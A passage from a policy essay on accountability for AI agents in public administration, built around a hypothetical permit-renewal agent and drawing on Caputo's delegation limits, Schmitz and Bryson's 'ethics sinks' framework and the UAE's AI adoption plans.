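The records need to cover people's choices too. A log of the agent's actions might show that an official named Petra closed the file on day 16, but not that a director had shortened the deadline from 60 days to 14 the previous winter. An investigator with only that log would probably blame Petra. Recording who set each rule, and when, makes this kind of scapegoating much harder.

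Logs mainly ensure answerability. They also provide evidence for blame and liability, but only if a court, an ombudsman or the nurse can obtain them. Keeping logs takes staff time and creates a privacy risk, since a complete record of 100,000 people's jobs and movements is attractive to hackers and to other parts of the state.

Shared records can also spread mistakes. At the meeting where the UAE's cabinet announced its plan for agents, it also approved policies to make digital records the official source of core data and to let public bodies collect data once and share it, WAM reported. This spares people from giving the same information repeatedly. But if the permit office wrongly records that the nurse is unemployed, agents at the health service and the housing office may act on the error. Correcting the entry should therefore reopen every decision that relied on it.

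### Limits on what an agent may do

Caputo treats the American rules on delegating power to agencies as a model for delegating to AI. Applied to the permit agent, this suggests four limits:

- **It may renew permits but not cancel them.** A wrong renewal does some harm, but usually much less than a wrong cancellation.
- **It may not exercise discretion.** It can check whether a payment exists, but an official decides whether there is a good excuse for a missing one.
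- **It may not pass its task to another agent without authorisation.** Otherwise the tax authority's agent could end up deciding who keeps a permit.
- **It must stop if its results are unusual.** If the agent normally flags about ten people a day, 200 nurses from one hospital should halt it.

The first limit is probably the most valuable, and it needn't take much staff time. If the agent renews 96,000 permits and leaves 4,000 doubtful ones to officials, who spend half an hour on each, their work comes to 2,000 hours, or a little more than one person's working year. Manish Ranjan of the research company IDC, quoted in Computer Weekly, similarly advises governments to settle beforehand which decisions they can automate fully, which need human review and which people should lead.

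The office has to write the limit carefully, though. If permits expire unless somebody renews them, an agent that leaves the nurse's file in a queue for three months has in effect cancelled her permit. The rule should keep her permit valid until an official decides.

Limits like these make it easier to tell who is responsible. An official decides every cancellation and can give the nurse reasons, and others can criticise a director for choosing to remove a limit. If the limits are part of the law, a court may also be able to treat a cancellation by the agent as invalid, so the nurse would never have lost her status. The main drawback is that agents lose some of the speed and autonomy that make them attractive. Officials could also become scapegoats again if the director cuts the half hour per case to two minutes, because they would still sign the cancellations but would no longer have time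 to judge them.

### A person with real discretion

Schmitz and Bryson propose three rules for a public body as a whole. It should keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. People must be able to verify that the system works correctly. And the body should use AI only where this doesn't weaken its ability to carry out the law faithfully or provide long-term stability.

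Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they wrongly treat something, such as an AI system, as a moral agent. They think ethics sinks result from how people design systems and institutions, and are not an unavoidable effect of AI. Calling a chatbot a minister is an obvious way to create an ethics sink, although Albania's decree partly prevents this by making Rama responsible.

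The first rule requires whoever is responsible to have both room to decide and something to lose. A person in a moral crumple zone has something to lose but no room to decide. In the permit case, Petra doesn't qualify because she closed the file when the deadline had passed, as the deadline required. The director meets both requirements, since he or she can change the deadline or stop the agent, and can be disciplined for failing to do so.

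Schmitz and Bryson think verification will remain possible as long as public bodies start from laws that people can read and produce results that people can understand. An official can telephone the hospital and ask whether the nurse works there without knowing how the agent reasons. Their argument is convincing for decisions that depend on a fact, but less so for an agent that chooses which of 100,000 people to investigate first. Each investigation may look reasonable even if the agent keeps choosing people from the same country, and the office would need statistics on the whole group to detect that.

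The third rule supports keeping experienced staff. Officials differ in their moral views and sometimes question instructions, which Schmitz and Bryson see as a source of stability. A caseworker who lives near the hospital might have known about the merger. If the office replaces thirty caseworkers with an agent, it loses that knowledge and the people who could take over if the agent fails or its vendor goes bankrupt.

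This framework is the most complete of these remedies because it combines answerability with accountability to someone who can impose a penalty. It is also the most expensive, because the office has to pay people who can check the agent and do some of its work. Schmitz and Bryson want public bodies to assign all responsibility for their results to people, but no office can assign blame in advance.

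A director with real discretion is unlikely to be a scapegoat, but she may have powers on the organisation chart that she doesn't have in practice. One way to check is to ask when somebody last stopped the agent and what happened to them afterwards.

The UAE's incentives could discourage officials from using such powers. The government will assess ministers and agency heads on how quickly they adopt AI and how well they master it. The criteria that WAM reported don't include how many people an agent wrongly refuses. A director who halted an agent for a month to investigate 200 cancelled permits would protect those nurses but could make her minister look slow.

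Schmitz and Bryson also want every line of accountability to lead to someone who answers to the public. In the UAE, officials answer to ministers, who answer to the country's hereditary rulers. The Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected, mainly gives advice. This arrangement long predates AI agents, and keeping logs or naming responsible officials cannot change it. A person who loses a permit there therefore depends even more on whether the office itself chooses to investigate.
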